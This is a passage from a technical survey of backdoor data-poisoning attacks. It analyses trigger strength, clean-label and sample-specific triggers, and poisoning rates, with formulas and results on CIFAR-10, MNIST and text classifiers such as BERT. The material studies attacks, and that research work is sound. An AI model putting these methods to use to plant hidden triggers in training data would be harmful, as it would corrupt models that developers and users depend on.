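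They use this result to explain why invisible triggers can work. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which leaves many directions almost unused. Camera noise and compression leave few directions completely unused, so the theorem describes a limiting case for photographs.

The theorem also extends to models that generate data. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, to draw digits. They added an eleventh class label, "10", and paired it with pictures of a 7 with a square in the corner. The model learned to draw those pictures for the new label and still drew images close to the real ones for the original labels, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. This is an easy case for an attacker because no clean example uses the label "10", so none conflicts with the backdoor.

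In the theorem, a tiny trigger does not reduce a classifier's clean accuracy asymptotically, but in practice it can still reduce it a lot. The faintest MNIST trigger has a norm of only about 0.008 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. To respond to it, the model's output must change from one class to the other over that distance. A function that steep usually takes more data, longer training or larger weights to learn. The theory assumes that the poisoned problem can be learned at the same rate as the clean one, up to a constant factor, and that constant may grow as the trigger shrinks.

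The theorems also hold the poisoning rate fixed while the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed when the rate shrinks towards zero, as it does when a constant number of documents poisons larger and larger language models. They expect the answer to depend on the data and the learning method. For example, a classifier that takes a majority vote among an input's 51 nearest training samples can't learn a backdoor from 25 poisoned samples, however strong the trigger is.

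### Stronger triggers in training, with the test trigger fixed

In Wang and colleagues' theory, the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues treat the two triggers separately, pointing out that practical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign, often restrict the trigger at test time, while the attacker can choose any strength for the trigger in the training data.

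The data again come from two Gaussian classes, labelled +1 and −1, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. The attacker picks samples from class −1 amounting to a fraction $\rho$ of the whole training set, adds a trigger of strength $s$ in a direction $v$, and changes their labels to +1. The linear model computes a weighted sum of the input features, with weights $\theta$, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. Training penalises large weights, with the strength of the penalty set by $\lambda$.

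We can describe what the model learns with two numbers. The clean alignment $h_\mu$ is the average score of a clean input from class +1, so a higher value means the model relies more on the real difference between the classes. The trigger alignment $h_v$ is how much one unit of trigger adds to the score.

Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. This is plausible for a small patch, and it also holds for most randomly chosen directions when inputs have many dimensions. For squared error, which trains the model to give every sample a score equal to its label, they obtain explicit formulas:

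$$h_\mu = \frac{\tau(1-2\rho)g_{\mu\mu} + \tau^2\rho(1-\rho)g_{\mu\mu}g_{vv}\,s^2}{D}, \qquad h_v = \frac{\tau\rho g_{vv}\big(1+2\tau(1-\rho)g_{\mu\mu}\big)s}{D},$$

$$D = 1+\tau g_{\mu\mu} + \tau\rho g_{vv}\big(1+\tau(1-\rho)g_{\mu\mu}\big)s^2.$$

The quantities $g_{\mu\mu}$ and $g_{vv}$ measure how easily the model can use the class difference and the trigger, respectively, given the penalty and the variation in the data. The factor $\tau$ depends on the number of data dimensions per training sample, but not on the trigger's strength.

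Setting $\tau = g_{\mu\mu} = g_{vv} = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$ shows how the formulas behave. They reduce to

$$h_\mu = \frac{0.9 + 0.0475\,s^2}{2 + 0.0975\,s^2}, \qquad h_v = \frac{0.145\,s}{2 + 0.0975\,s^2}.$$

The last column of the table gives the average score of a triggered input from class −1 when the test trigger's strength is fixed at 4. A positive score means the attack usually works.

| Training strength $s$ | Clean alignment | Trigger alignment | Score with test strength 4 |
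|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0 | −0.450 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.069 | −0.175 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.121 | 0.029 |
| 4.5 | 0.468 | 0.164 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.481 | 0.123 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.071 | −0.202 |
| No limit | 0.487 | 0 | −0.487 |

Clean alignment rises steadily with trigger strength. It would be 0.500 without any poison, and mislabelled samples with no trigger reduce it by 0.050. A very strong trigger recovers 0.037 of that loss. The remaining 0.013 comes from having fewer correctly labelled samples, because a weight of 95% on clean samples alone gives the same value, $0.95/1.95 = 0.487$. In this example, false labels therefore cause about three-quarters of the damage from an undetectable trigger, and the loss of clean data causes the rest.

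Trigger alignment peaks at a trigger strength of about 4.5 and declines as the trigger gets stronger. The model must raise each poisoned sample's score by about 1.49, from about −0.49 to 1. If the training trigger has a strength of 20, a small weight on it produces almost all of that change. If an attacker later uses a trigger of strength 4, the same weight produces only a fifth as much change, and the score stays negative.

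The peak moves with the poisoning rate, and by the same formulas, it is at a strength of about 10 when the rate is 1%. For small rates, the model's fit to the poison depends almost entirely on $\rho s^2$, the same combination of poisoning rate and strength as in the simple linear model of the previous section.

In these formulas, adding more poison lowers clean alignment at any trigger strength, but it raises trigger alignment only up to a point. In the example, raising the rate above 5% reduces trigger alignment if the training strength is above about 47. At a rate of 20%, the threshold is about 10. Above these thresholds, the poison already has enough influence for the model to fit it with a small weight.

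### How far the result extends beyond squared error

Many classifiers train with logistic loss, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer but hardly changes once a sample is far on the correct side of the boundary. Flynn and colleagues prove that trigger alignment still peaks at a finite trigger strength $s$, then falls towards zero at least as fast as $\ln s / s$. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that they soon stop influencing the weights.

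The result about clean performance is weaker for such losses. With unlimited data, the poisoned model approaches the model trained without the poisoned samples as the trigger becomes very strong. Flynn and colleagues also show that one training step on the poisoned data, starting from the clean solution, lowers clean alignment at every trigger strength. Unlike the formula for squared error, these results don't prove that clean alignment always rises as the trigger gets stronger.

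In both theories, the trigger works best in the direction of least variance. If $v$ is one of the data's principal directions, with variance $s_v^2$, then $g_{vv} = 1/(\lambda + \tau s_v^2)$. When the clean data don't vary in that direction, $g_{vv}$ equals $1/\lambda$, which is large but finite. An extremely faint trigger then has little effect unless the penalty $\lambda$ is also very small. This limits how far the theorem that a trigger of any length can succeed in an unused direction applies in practice, because it assumes a learner flexible enough to exploit such a trigger.

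### Why lower alignment means lower accuracy only with limited data

A lower clean alignment doesn't by itself make a linear classifier less accurate. Halving every weight halves every score, but a positive score remains positive and no prediction changes. Accuracy depends on the average score relative to its spread:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. In a simplified case, Flynn and colleagues split the variance into three parts,

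$$\sigma^2 = a\,h_\mu^2 + s_v^2 h_v^2 + \zeta.$$

The first part, in which $a$ is a constant, comes from the weights that separate the classes. The second comes from the weight on the trigger. The third, $\zeta$, is called a noise floor and comes from random errors in the weights that arise because the model learned from a limited sample. The noise floor is proportional to $p/n$, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training samples.

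With unlimited data, $\zeta$ is zero. When the trigger's contribution is also negligible, $h_\mu$ cancels out of the ratio and clean accuracy doesn't depend on it. With limited data, shrinking $h_\mu$ weakens the useful signal but leaves the random errors in place, so clean accuracy falls.

Suppose that each class mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so that $a = 1/4$ and accuracy without noise is 97.7%. With $\zeta = 0.015$, accuracy is 96.1% at a clean alignment of 0.450 and 96.3% at 0.487. These figures use $\tau = 1$, which strictly applies to unlimited data, but a smaller $\tau$ would change only the numbers and not the pattern. The gain would be hard to see in a single training run.

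The noise floor should also fall as the trigger gets stronger, which adds to the gain. For squared error, $\zeta$ is proportional to the average squared training error. With no trigger, the mislabelled samples in the example have an average score of −0.45 and a label of 1, so the model misses by 1.45 on average. Ignoring the spread of scores within each group, these samples contribute 0.105 to the average squared error, although they are only 5% of the data, and the clean samples contribute 0.287. With a very strong trigger, the poisoned samples contribute nothing and the clean samples' contribution falls to 0.250. If the larger error without a trigger made $\zeta$ a third higher, at 0.020, accuracy would start at 95.5% instead of 96.1%.

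When a trigger is too faint for the model to learn, the poisoned samples act like label noise. Their false labels pull the model's weights away from the real difference between the classes and make all the weights less certain. Both effects matter most when there are few samples relative to the number of dimensions.

### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, with about 9,600 training and 2,400 test images. They poisoned 5% of the training data by adding a two-by-two-pixel patch to the corner of airplane pictures and labelling them as automobiles. They varied the patch's norm from 0 to 1.5 in training and fixed it at 0.5 at test time, which changes each affected colour value by about 37 out of 255. They repeated every setting 25 times.

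With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with the strength of the training trigger, while ASR rose to a peak and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances as the real photographs gave nearly the same curves, and both sets of curves were close to the theoretical prediction. This is good evidence that the Gaussian assumption leaves out little that matters here for a linear classifier.

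They also calculated how much each part contributes to the variance of the scores for these two classes. The class difference accounts for 80%, the noise floor for just under 20%, and the trigger for less than 1%. There were 0.32 dimensions per training image. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another, which leaves the exact percentages slightly uncertain.)

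Over 25 random splits of the data, ResNet-18, a deep network that the proofs don't cover, showed the same increase in clean accuracy with training strength and the same peak in ASR. In a separate test with a trigger norm of 0.5 in both training and testing, triggers along low-variance directions were the most effective. Flynn and colleagues also repeated the strength experiment with other test strengths, to check that the shape of the curve did not depend on using 0.5.

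### Why the two theories disagree about strong triggers

Wang and colleagues conclude that a stronger trigger makes a better attack, while Flynn and colleagues find that it can make a worse one. Both can be true because only Wang and colleagues strengthen the trigger at test time as well as in training.

The formulas for squared error show the difference clearly. If the test trigger in the worked example is always as strong as the training trigger, the average score of a triggered input is

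$$s\,h_v - h_\mu = \frac{0.0975\,s^2 - 0.9}{2 + 0.0975\,s^2}.$$

The score keeps rising when the test trigger is strengthened along with the training trigger, from −0.45 with no trigger to 0.27 at a strength of 4.5, 0.75 at 10 and 0.93 at 20. The weight on each unit of trigger still declines at high strengths, but the test trigger grows fast enough to make up for it. When the test strength is fixed at 4, the same model's score falls from 0.19 at a training strength of 4.5 to −0.20 at 20.

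In both theories, a stronger training trigger improves clean performance, but for different reasons. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, it reduces the overlap between clean and poisoned inputs, which matters even with unlimited data. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, it improves accuracy almost entirely because data is limited.

Part of this difference comes from what they measure. Wang and colleagues count errors in estimated probabilities, so a model that outputs 0.95 when the correct value is 1 has a positive risk. Flynn and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the final decision, which such an error doesn't change. Their model also can't change its predictions in only one small region to fit the poisoned examples there, as a flexible learner can.

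### What remains unproved for deep networks

A deep network learns its own representation of images, which poisoned training data can change. Wang and colleagues allow their inputs to be the output of a network's earlier layers, but treat those layers as fixed. A direction in which pixels vary little may not correspond to one in which the internal features vary little. In the experiments of Truong and colleagues, a pattern built from low-variance pixel directions did worst on CIFAR-10, although the ResNet-18 test suggests the opposite. The two studies differ in network, training method and number of classes, so they don't show which finding is more typical.

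*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) comes closer to a real network by analyzing how a two-layer network learns when only its first layer is trained. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains a feature that reveals the class. There are $K$ such features, all equally common. To poison an image, the attacker replaces a background patch with a trigger and changes the label.

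Early in training, correctly labelled images strengthen the network's response to the real features, and mislabelled ones weaken it. With a poisoning rate of $\rho$, the net push is proportional to $1-2\rho$, the same factor that appears in the formula for clean alignment when the trigger has no strength. The time the network needs to learn the trigger is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\rho\,\|v\|^3},$$

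where $\|v\|$ is the trigger's norm. Halving the norm makes learning take eight times as long, or requires eight times as much poison for the same speed. At a poisoning rate of 1% and with ten features, the network learns the trigger before the features only if the trigger's norm is more than about twice theirs.

These results suggest that a faint trigger can also do harm by taking longer to learn. Until the network learns the trigger, it can't account for the false labels, which keep interfering with its learning of the real features. The cube comes from the activation function Li and Liu chose, however, so we shouldn't expect the exact relation between norm and poison to hold in other networks. Li and Liu also leave image noise out of this part of the analysis, which removes the random errors that matter most in the theory of Flynn and colleagues.

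The evidence from ResNet-18 is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one architecture, two classes, one small patch and a poisoning rate of 5%. Flynn and colleagues' theoretical curves go up to 1.1 dimensions per training sample. The network in the ResNet-18 experiment has about eleven million parameters, more than a thousand per image, so it can memorise mislabelled pictures in ways that a linear model on pixels can't. This memorisation might protect the rest of the task from false labels or damage predictions for similar images.

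The linear model also has no constant term, so it can't favor the target class regardless of the input, as most real classifiers can. When all the false labels are for one class, a network that fails to detect the trigger may shift its predictions towards that class, which could lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Neither the CIFAR-10 curves nor the proofs separate this shift from the effects of alignment and noise. Measuring each class's accuracy at each trigger strength would help separate them, because the shift should lower accuracy on airplanes and raise it on automobiles.

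## Poisoned samples with correct labels

False labels can lower clean accuracy when a network fails to detect the trigger. A clean-label attack avoids this problem, because a picture of a bird labelled "bird" is a correct example whether or not the network detects the trigger. But the correct label also makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can learn to predict the label from the bird without using the trigger.

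### Why a true label teaches the trigger less

Most classifiers train by minimising $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to a sample's label. Raising the score of that label reduces this loss at a rate of $1-p$. If the sample contains a trigger of strength $s$, its push on the weight that responds to the trigger is therefore proportional to

$$s(1-p).$$

Suppose a partly trained network gives "bird" a probability of 98% for a photograph of a bird and 1% for a photograph of a truck. A factor of 0.99 then scales the training update from a triggered truck labelled "bird", while a factor of only 0.02 scales the update from a triggered bird. At that stage of training, it takes about fifty clean-label samples to match one dirty-label sample.

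This gap does not exist at the start of training. An untrained network with ten classes assigns each a probability of about 10%, so the factor is about 0.9 for both samples. A clean-label trigger can therefore succeed if the network learns it before it learns to recognise birds.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found signs of such a head start when they attached a shallow side branch to an image network. Within the first six passes through the data, the training signal on poisoned images became much stronger in the side branch than in the main network, while on clean images the two stayed level. This happened with clean-label attacks too. However, the side branch had an attention mechanism that favours trigger-like patterns, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network learns triggers equally early.

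Clean-label attacks are also difficult because the trigger appears only on birds during training, where the rest of the image supports the same label. To make the model classify a truck as a bird at test time, the trigger has to outweigh everything that makes the image look like a truck, and the training data included no examples of that conflict.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* helps separate the two obstacles by testing trained networks on the trigger alone, without a photograph. With 300 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, ResNet-18 assigned 80% of the bare triggers to the target class, but its attack success rate (ASR) on real photographs was only 14%. With 1,000 poisoned images, the figures were 98% and 47%. The network had apparently learned the trigger, but the features of the photographs often outweighed it. The evidence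 would be stronger with an unpoisoned network for comparison, because the target class was airplanes and a nearly uniform picture may look like sky.

### Weaker natural features or a better trigger

An attacker can increase $s(1-p)$ in two ways. They can lower $p$ by making the poisoned image's natural features less informative, so that the network has to rely on something else to predict the label. Or they can raise $s$ by choosing a trigger that the network learns more easily, such as one that resembles features it already associates with the target class.

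*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier attacks used these ideas. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) altered target-class images to make them hard to classify. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) laid a fixed wave pattern over target-class images, without optimising anything. Narcissus, by Zeng and colleagues, optimises one trigger for all images using a surrogate, a substitute network that the attacker trains. COMBAT (2024) trains a trigger generator jointly with other components.

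*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* tested the two remedies separately and together, using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 16/255, changes designed to mislead a cleanly trained network gave an ASR of 22%, and changes designed to be easy to learn gave 30%. Combining them gave 93%. Clean accuracy was 91% or 92% in all three cases.

Careful design mattered much less when the trigger was stronger. At a strength of 32/255, the two methods reached 80% and 93% separately and 99% combined. A fixed pattern of random noise also reached 99%, up from 12% at half that strength. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the design work by accepting a more visible trigger.

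This also explains why published success rates for clean-label attacks are hard to compare. The same paper tested seven earlier methods with 500 poisoned images. Success rates were 70% to 98% under the methods' original settings, many of which allow a stronger trigger at test time than in training. When the training and test triggers were both limited to 16/255, the rates were 23% to 75%. The method of Turner and colleagues fell from 96% to 23%, and Narcissus fell from 92% to 50%. Some triggers had to be compressed to fit the limit, which may have weakened them more than a redesign would have.

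### Which samples carry the trigger

An attacker can also lower $p$ by choosing samples that are already hard to classify, without altering their natural features. In dirty-label attacks, random choice often works well enough because most samples from other classes strongly contradict their new label. Selection matters more when the labels are correct, because the samples differ much more in how much the trigger can help the model fit the label.

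In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) measured this effect on film reviews and hate speech. They poisoned 2% of the training texts with four kinds of trigger: an inserted sentence, inserted words, a changed writing style and a changed sentence structure. They attacked three pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and an LSTM, an older type of network, which they trained from scratch.

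Poisoning randomly selected target-class texts gave an average ASR of 42% across all 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. Poisoning the texts that a surrogate model scored as least likely to belong to the target class raised the average to 68%. One of the largest gains was for words inserted into long film reviews, where BERT's ASR rose from 6.5% to 93.9%.

Failed training runs may account for part of the average gain. In six random-selection results, ASR was exactly zero and clean accuracy was 86.0% on hate speech or 49.9% on short film reviews. A model that gives every text the same label would be expected to get these scores. Without these six results, the average gain falls from 25.5 to 19.5 points, which is still large. The LSTM gained only about three points on average, so the benefit depends strongly on the victim model.

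Selecting hard examples could itself reduce clean accuracy, because they may teach the model something that easy ones don't. In most of the BERT results, clean accuracy changed by no more than about a percentage point in either direction. The gain with inserted words was an exception, with clean accuracy falling from 92.6% to 90.6%. Sampling error can't explain a two-point drop on 25,000 test reviews. Poisoning the same kind of hard reviews with the style trigger left clean accuracy at 92.8%, so the choice of samples alone is unlikely to be the cause.

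Kirci and Gursoy also varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10%, using the style trigger and the hardest samples. Clean accuracy stayed near 90% on all three datasets. On the long film reviews, ASR was close to 100% at a rate of 1% or 2% and levelled off at about 2%. It levelled off at about 5% on the other set of film reviews. On hate speech, it rose from zero to about 60% over the whole range.

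The flat accuracy curves are weaker evidence than they look. The film reviews are about half positive and half negative, so even a 10% poisoning rate affects only about a fifth of the target class and leaves plenty of clean examples. On hate speech, a model that always predicted the more common label would apparently score 86%, so an average accuracy near 90% could hide a large drop on the rarer label.

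### From hundreds of images to twenty

For a given trigger design, ASR rises with both the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, as it does when the poisoned images have false labels. The table shows results for the combined method in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The three doses are 6%, 10% and 20% of the target class. ASR here includes test images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would have an ASR of about 10%.

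| Perturbation budget | ASR with 300 / 500 / 1,000 images (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14 / 33 / 47 | 93 / 92 / 90 |
| 16/255 | 86 / 93 / 94 | 93 / 91 / 93 |
| 24/255 | 96 / 99 / 99 | 92 / 92 / 91 |
| 32/255 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 92 / 92 / 90 |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised ASR far more than did more than tripling the number of poisoned images. ASR was 86% with 300 images at 16/255, but 47% with 1,000 images at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 93% for the unpoisoned network and zero to three points lower for the poisoned networks. At 16/255, it fell by two points between 300 and 500 images, then recovered at 1,000, so differences of this size may be due to training noise.

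Zhu and colleagues reran the two methods from 2019 at a poisoning rate of 10%, which by their definition covers every target-class image in CIFAR-10. Barni and colleagues' wave pattern reached an ASR of 70.5%, and Turner and colleagues' method reached 95.4%. By comparison, Lukas and Kerschbaum's dirty-label patch reached 99% with twenty poisoned images.

Yang and colleagues report that a clean-label attack can now come close to that. Their fixed trigger reached an average ASR of 95.7% over five runs on CIFAR-10, with twenty poisoned images (0.4% of the target class) and a budget of 10/255. An unpoisoned network assigned 5.2% of the same triggered images to the target class. Clean accuracy was 94.55% with the backdoor and 94.14% without it.

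Yang and colleagues gave nine other clean-label methods the same twenty images. The best reached 35%, by editing the content of the images without a limit on pixel changes, and none of the others exceeded about 10%. The combined method from the table above scored 10%, although it had reached 93% in its own paper with 25 times as many images and a stronger trigger. Yang and colleagues chose a number of images at which their own attack works, so the comparison shows that their attack needs fewer poisoned images, not that the other methods fail in general.

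All nine rival methods left clean accuracy slightly above the unpoisoned network's, by up to 1.1 points. Twenty altered images are unlikely to improve a network trained on 50,000, so the baseline was probably a little low by chance. These differences indicate how much clean accuracy can vary for reasons other than the poison.

The trigger's effectiveness fits the idea that a pattern is easier to learn when it stands out from the ordinary variation in photographs. Yang and colleagues derived their pattern from general assumptions about that variation, without using any training images. But standing out isn't sufficient. When they used the real training images to optimise a pattern directly for their statistical measure, its ASR was only 10% with the same dose and budget. The eight patterns in that test had ASRs ranging from 0.6% to 95.7%.

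A single poisoned image gave an average ASR of 74% on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network gains little from learning the trigger when the labels are correct, unless it learns the trigger very early or memorises the image partly by its trigger. The average is over five runs and may hide wide differences between networks.

The small dose was less effective on some networks and datasets. Twenty images gave an ASR of 99% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only 36% on ViT-Small, a transformer trained from scratch. Raising the dose to 100 images increased the transformer's ASR to 54% and changed its clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack needed 520 images and a budget of 16/255 to reach an ASR of 84%. Those 520 images were 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 images, ASR was only 59%.

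### Where the loss of clean accuracy falls

A clean-label attack alters only images of the target class, so that class is the first place to look for a drop in accuracy. If ten classes have the same number of test images and accuracy falls by three points on only one of them, overall accuracy falls by just 0.3 points.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* gives unusually direct evidence because it reports both measures at very high poisoning rates. Its experiments poisoned 1,000 to 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplane images. The triggers were random noise, a faint blend with an image of another class, and the paper's own design, each at three strengths. The table gives clean accuracy for random noise at 8/255 and the average for all nine triggers. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the unpoisoned network's accuracy was 93% overall and 94% on airplanes.

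| Poisoned airplane images | Random noise, overall (%) | Random noise, airplanes (%) | Nine-trigger average, overall (%) | Nine-trigger average, airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92 | 91 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 92 | 91 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 90 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 88 | 89.4 | 88.1 |

With random noise as the trigger, quadrupling the poisoning rate lowered overall accuracy from 92% to 90% and airplane accuracy from 91% to 88%. Airplane accuracy fell by two to five points with all nine triggers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A three-point drop with one trigger would be only suggestive, because airplane accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

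On average over the nine triggers, airplane accuracy fell by 3.3 points, which accounts for only 0.33 of the 2.0 points lost overall, so the other nine classes must have lost about 1.9 points each on average. One possible reason is that the networks came to associate some natural textures with the trigger and labelled other objects as airplanes. Airplane accuracy would not reveal those errors because it is measured only on images of airplanes. Measuring how often ordinary images of other classes are labelled as the target class would test this explanation.

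The loss of clean airplanes could explain all of the damage to the target class at the highest poisoning rate. If the class's error followed the square-root rule and depended only on its own clean images, cutting them from 5,000 to 1,000 would raise the error from 6% to $6\% \times \sqrt{5} \approx 13.4\%$, which is above the measured average of 11.9%. A poisoned airplane still shows an airplane, so the network probably learns something useful from it, which would make the actual increase in error smaller than the rule predicts. An experimenter could test this explanation by removing the same 4,000 images instead of poisoning them.

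Fainter triggers did not reduce accuracy more. With 4,000 poisoned images, random noise at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 left airplane accuracy at 88%, 88% and 87%. In the MNIST brightness experiment, which used false labels, the faintest trigger did by far the most harm. This difference is consistent with label errors causing the harm from faint triggers, because a clean-label sample is still a correct example when the model does not detect its trigger.

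With a hundred classes, overall accuracy is even less informative about the target class. In the 100-class ImageNet experiment of Yang and colleagues, overall accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.9%. That drop is within sampling error, but a 40-point fall in accuracy on the target class alone would also produce it. The attack poisoned 40% of that class, so a substantial loss there is possible.

Not every drop in overall accuracy comes from the poison. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* reports a fall from 76% to 72% on CIFAR-100 with 400 poisoned images, or 80% of one class. Misclassifying every test image in that class would lower overall accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy also fell to 71% in a run with a weaker trigger, fewer poisoned images and an attack success rate of only 4%. The drops therefore seem more likely to come from a difference between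 the clean and poisoned training runs than from the backdoor, although the poison could have harmed the other 99 classes.

### A bound on clean error

The same paper proves that clean error can't grow without limit as long as some clean target-class images remain. Let $\alpha$ be the class-relative rate and $\hat e$ the network's error on the poisoned training set. For $m$ classes, $N$ training samples and networks of width $W$ and depth $D$, the bound is

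$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\hat e + O\!\left(\frac{WD}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

It holds with probability at least $1-\delta-O(1/N)$ for any trigger and any training method. The notation $O$ hides constants that don't depend on the quantities inside it.

A simple count shows where the factor $1-\alpha$ comes from. All images from the other classes are clean, so errors on them count fully in $\hat e$. In the target class, only a share $1-\alpha$ of the images is clean. To estimate the error on ordinary target-class images from those that remain, we have to scale up their errors by $1/(1-\alpha)$. The paper's factor has the same structure, since

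$$\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha} = 2 + \frac{2}{1-\alpha}.$$

The extra factor of 2 loosens the bound. It arises because the proof uses a standard result on a selected subset of the clean training images that behaves like a random sample of ordinary data. The poisoned images contribute nothing to the guarantee, though they may still help the network learn the class.

The factor is 4.5 when $\alpha = 0.2$ and 12 when $\alpha = 0.8$, so a training error of 1% would contribute 4.5% or 12% to the bound. When $\alpha$ reaches 1, the factor becomes infinite, because no clean image is left for measuring how the network classifies ordinary members of the target class.

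The remaining terms make the bound too loose to predict a real network's accuracy. For a network of width 100 and depth 10 trained on 50,000 unpoisoned images in ten classes, the first of these terms is $1{,}000 \times \sqrt{10/50{,}000} \approx 14$ before multiplying by the hidden constant, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. But the terms shrink as the dataset grows, so the theorem shows that, with enough data, a network of fixed size can still learn the clean task at a fixed class-relative poisoning rate below 100% if it fits the poisoned data well.

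The bound also covers only the average error over all classes. A guarantee of at most 2% average error across ten equally common classes would still allow 20% error in the target class.

### Whether the price is accuracy, poison or preparation

At low poisoning rates, there is little evidence that correctly labeled poisoned samples reduce clean accuracy more than mislabeled ones. The measured changes are about as large as the differences between training runs, and a correct label does no harm when the network fails to detect the trigger. The clearest drops in clean accuracy occurred only when the attacker poisoned a large part of the target class.

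Poisoned samples with correct labels can still reduce clean accuracy indirectly, because the attack may need more of them and takes them all from one class. A direct comparison would use the same trigger to plant one backdoor with correct labels and another with incorrect labels, adjust the poisoning rates until the attack success rates matched, and then measure clean accuracy on every class.

The other main drawback has been the preparation required. Yang and colleagues found that six methods that rely on surrogate networks or optimisation generally took 1,000 to 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours) to generate their poison. The combined method in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* took 430 minutes to train its two helper networks for CIFAR-10, more than three times as long as training the victim model. Kirci and Gursoy's selection method also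 requires a surrogate model, as well as access to the training data.

Yang and colleagues' trigger takes less than 0.1 seconds to prepare, so attacks with correct labels don't always need long preparation. They also don't always need many poisoned samples, at least against convolutional networks on small images. However, when the defender strongly blurred the images before classification, the low-dose attack's ASR fell to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10% and 13% on the ImageNet subset.

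## Triggers that differ from one input to the next

Most of the attacks described so far put the same pattern on every poisoned image, so the network can learn the backdoor by recognising that pattern. A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image, so the network has to learn to recognise a whole family of changes, including ones that weren't in the training data.

A weighted sum of pixels is badly suited to detecting triggers that differ from one input to the next. Suppose that each of $k$ poisoned images receives a change of length $s$ in its own random direction. The changes mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a length of only about $s/\sqrt{k}$. With 5,000 poisoned images that is $s/71$, so there is almost no common pattern to detect. A deep network can still succeed if one of its internal features responds to every change in the family, because the later layers then receive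 a signal as consistent as the one a fixed white square would produce.

### What the varying triggers have in common

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used a second network, called a generator, to draw a separate pattern for each image. They trained it together with the classifier and rewarded it for giving different images different patterns. They also required that a pattern made for one image not work on another, so the classifier has to check whether the pattern belongs with the image. The patterns vary from image to image but are still visible, and Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural.

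*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a single random, smooth field of small displacements to warp every poisoned image. The pixel changes differ from image to image, because shifting an edge changes many pixels while shifting a plain patch of sky changes none. But the warp itself is always the same, so the network can learn to recognise it.

In a test of whether people could see the warp, 40 volunteers learned how the attack worked and then looked at a mixture of 25 genuine and 25 altered traffic signs. They took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with 8.7% of signs with a patch and 1.4% of signs with a blended overlay. Guessing would give 50%, so the warp is hard to see but not quite invisible.

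A third design hides the same short string of text in every poisoned image, as faint noise that differs from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to write the string into an image and a decoder to read it back. The classifier doesn't use the decoder, so it has to learn to detect some trace of the string.

Li and colleagues define a trigger as sample-specific if no two images receive the same one. This condition is weak because a white square with a little random noise added would meet it, and a network could ignore the noise and learn the square. The rule that one image's trigger must not work on another image is stricter because it tests what the network has learned.

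The three attacks also differ in what the attacker can do. Li and colleagues' attacker can only alter training data, while the attacker in both of Nguyen and Tran's papers runs the whole training process and hands over a finished model.

### Scores in the original papers

All three papers used a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives Nguyen and Tran's results from 2020 and 2021 for attacks with a single target class. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column shows accuracy on images with a false trigger that the network should ignore, either a pattern made for another image or a randomly altered warp.

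| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy with a false trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| WaNet, MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |

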